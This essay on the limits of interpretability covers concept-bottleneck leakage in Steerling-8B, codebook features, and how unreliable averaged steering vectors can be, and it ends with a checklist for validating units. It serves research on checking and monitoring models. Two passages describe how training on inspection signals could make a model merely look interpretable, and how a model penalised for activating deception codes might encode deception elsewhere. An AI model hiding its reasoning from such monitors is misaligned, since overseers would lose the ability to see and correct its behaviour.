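*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that could be adapted to codes. A simple classifier learns to predict the answer from only the least relevant concepts, once with the model's scores and once with the true values. If it predicts better from the model's scores, they contain information that the concept names don't describe. For codes, a researcher could try to detect football texts using only codes labelled as months or punctuation, and compare the result with a classifier that receives the actual months and punctuation marks. This comparison is needed because football articles may mention some months more often than other articles do.

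### What a remainder lets through

Leakage is worse when the named concepts don't cover everything the task requires. Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts from their datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model. They also found more in 7 of 9 when the last step was linear but the task was not. Both conditions may apply to Steerling-8B, since no list of concepts covers everything in language and the model computes its output scores linearly. The experiments used small classifiers, so they are a reason to test Steerling-8B for leakage but don't show that it has much.

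Adding unnamed units for whatever the named ones leave out, as Steerling-8B does, doesn't always stop the named units from carrying other information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with three independent concepts, where the answer was yes if at least two were present. They gave the model labels for only two of the concepts and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. An ordinary network that received the true values of the two labelled concepts scored 0.875, but the bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two named units must have carried information about the third concept. When they added an unnamed unit, the named units still carried that information, and the unnamed unit didn't represent the third concept consistently from one training run to the next.

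Training can discourage named and unnamed units from overlapping, but the usual measures of overlap miss some of it. Two quantities can be uncorrelated even if one determines the other. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² have zero correlation. When Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that removes correlations between concepts, they could still predict each concept from the units meant for others.

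Steering a model by removing a named concept may therefore leave related information elsewhere. In the earlier Steerling-8B example, removing every named concept would still leave half of the token's score.

A low leakage score doesn't rule out such a bypass. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares the leakage scores of four concept model designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth scored 0.002. But the fourth predicts the answer directly from the image, so its score can be low because the answer doesn't depend on the concepts. Leakage scores are therefore meaningful only alongside a test of whether removing the concepts changes the answer.

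### Training a model to look interpretable

Steerling-8B raises another concern because its training rewards concept activity that matches labels. In a forum post about Guide Labs' announcement of the model, a reader called this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Such training may improve the signals without changing what they are supposed to reveal. The model could then look interpretable while the concepts it displays have no effect on its decisions.

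Madsen and colleagues' paper answers the last part of this objection. The concepts are on the path to the output, so removing a concept's contribution there, with everything else fixed, changes each token's score by exactly the predicted amount.

However, this exactness follows from the arithmetic and would hold for any vector. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the output token's vector is (1, 1), so the score is 3. We could pick the vector (5, −4), name it "medicine", and call what is left of the activation, (−3, 5), the remainder. "Medicine" would contribute 1 to the score and the remainder 2. Removing "medicine" would lower the score by 1 as predicted, even though we chose the vector and its name arbitrarily.

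The evidence that Steerling-8B's concepts matter is better, because its training discouraged dependence on the remainder and the remainder contributes only a small share of the output scores. But this doesn't show that the labels describe what the concepts do. Another model read each passage and assigned the labels, so a unit might learn that a passage is about medicine while the layers before the concept module choose the advice for some other reason. Madsen and colleagues accept a version of this point when they describe a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender.

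Researchers could help settle this by training small models to let a hidden cue, such as the writer's apparent gender, decide certain answers. They would train some models with the concept labels and some without, then use a probe that played no part in training to check where the models represent the cue. The results would support the objection if the probe detected the cue but the displayed concepts did not reveal it, especially if this mismatch grew as training put more weight on the labels. If the concepts did reveal the cue, and removing those concepts removed the bias, the results would favour Guide Labs' approach.

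An easier control would be to train a model with the labels shuffled between passages. Its scores would still split exactly into contributions, so passing a test isn't evidence for the labels if this model passes it as easily as the real one.

Codebook features are less exposed to this problem because their training doesn't reward any particular interpretation. The problem could return if developers trained a model to keep certain codes inactive, such as those associated with deception. The model might then learn to represent deception with other codes or in parts of the network without codebooks.

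### Effects that vary between inputs

Even a unit with the right label may work on some inputs and backfire on others. The best evidence concerns steering vectors made by averaging. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis released more widely in 2026, tested them on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set concerned one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Braun proceeded as follows:

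1. For each of 250 questions, record the model's activation after the answer that shows the behaviour and after the answer that does not.
2. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences to get the steering vector.
3. Add this vector while the model answers 500 other questions.
4. Measure how much the score of the behaviour's answer rises relative to the other answer.

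Steering had a positive average effect over all the datasets, but it moved the scores in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Such a move does not always change the model's answer, so these figures overstate how often steering would visibly backfire.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be reliable. One was how closely the individual differences pointed in the same direction as their average. Suppose the difference is (1, 0) for two questions out of three and (−1, 0) for the third. The average is (⅓, 0), which points the right way for the first two and the wrong way for the third, and is a third as long as the individual differences. In Braun's data, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most reliable behaviours and more than four times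 as long for the least reliable.

The other predictor was how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separated along the steering direction. Braun measured this by dividing the distance between the two averages by the typical spread around them. If the groups overlap, the same shift will be too small for some inputs and too large for others.

Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but none was clearly better, and steering still shifted answers the wrong way on 29–43% of questions. This suggests that the main problem is how the model represents the behaviour, which a single direction may not capture. But the evidence is correlational and comes from one older model's multiple-choice answers.

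These causes apply only partly to codes. A steering vector adds the same shift to every activation, while replacing code c with code t adds t − c, which depends on the original code. With k = 1, the codebook's output after the replacement is always exactly t. But the later layers combine t with a residual stream that differs between inputs, so they may respond differently each time. With k = 8, the other seven codes also vary. Codes can also have a problem similar to poor separation. If a code is often active when its supposed property is absent, activating it may not reliably produce that property.

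Tamkin and colleagues report only averages and overall shares, so their results don't show how large this variation is. These figures could hide cases in which steering made the intended result less likely.

If steering works on all n randomly chosen test inputs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Forty successes out of forty are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 7%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 successes without a failure.

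### Unfamiliar text and further training

Steering tends to weaken when inputs differ from those used to develop it. Braun describes a 2024 study in which Tan and colleagues added supportive or hostile instructions to the prompts and found consistently smaller effects. Vectors transferred best when the model already tended to show the behaviour without steering, which is when steering is least needed.

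Codes may have the same weakness, because people label them from a particular collection of text. A code that reliably marks football in Wikipedia articles might mean something else in a chat or a computer program. Tamkin and colleagues found that the same layer of the state-machine model could store different information at the first and second digits of a state, so they advise caution about claims that a layer or head stores a certain concept.

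Fine-tuning a codebook model changes the layers that produce the activations and may also change the codes themselves, so code 2,543 can respond to different text afterward. One way to check is to compare the tokens that activate the code before and after fine-tuning. If it was active on 100 tokens each time but only 60 were the same, the overlap is 60 of the 140 tokens that activated it at either time, or 43%, and its old label should be rechecked.

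The codes or features in a post-hoc dictionary stay fixed while the model changes, so they match it less and less. Adding the reconstruction error back would hide this growing mismatch. Further training can also make control more reliable, as the steering training in Steerling-8B's mid-training did.

### Checks before relying on a unit

1. **Baselines.** Compare the unit with random units that are active about as often and changed by the same amount. Also compare it with simply asking for the behaviour in the prompt, which had the best average score in AxBench.
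2. **Removal.** Switch the unit off where the behaviour already occurs, and check whether the behaviour stops. If it continues, look for the same information in other units, the remainder and parts of the model without a bottleneck.
3. **Side effects.** Score fluency and unrelated abilities, and count the answers that change from right to wrong as well as those that improve.
4. **Spread.** Report the effect on each input, including the share that moves the wrong way, and include kinds of text that played no part in choosing or labelling the unit.
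5. **Retesting.** Repeat the label check and the steering tests after any further training, even if the unit itself was frozen.
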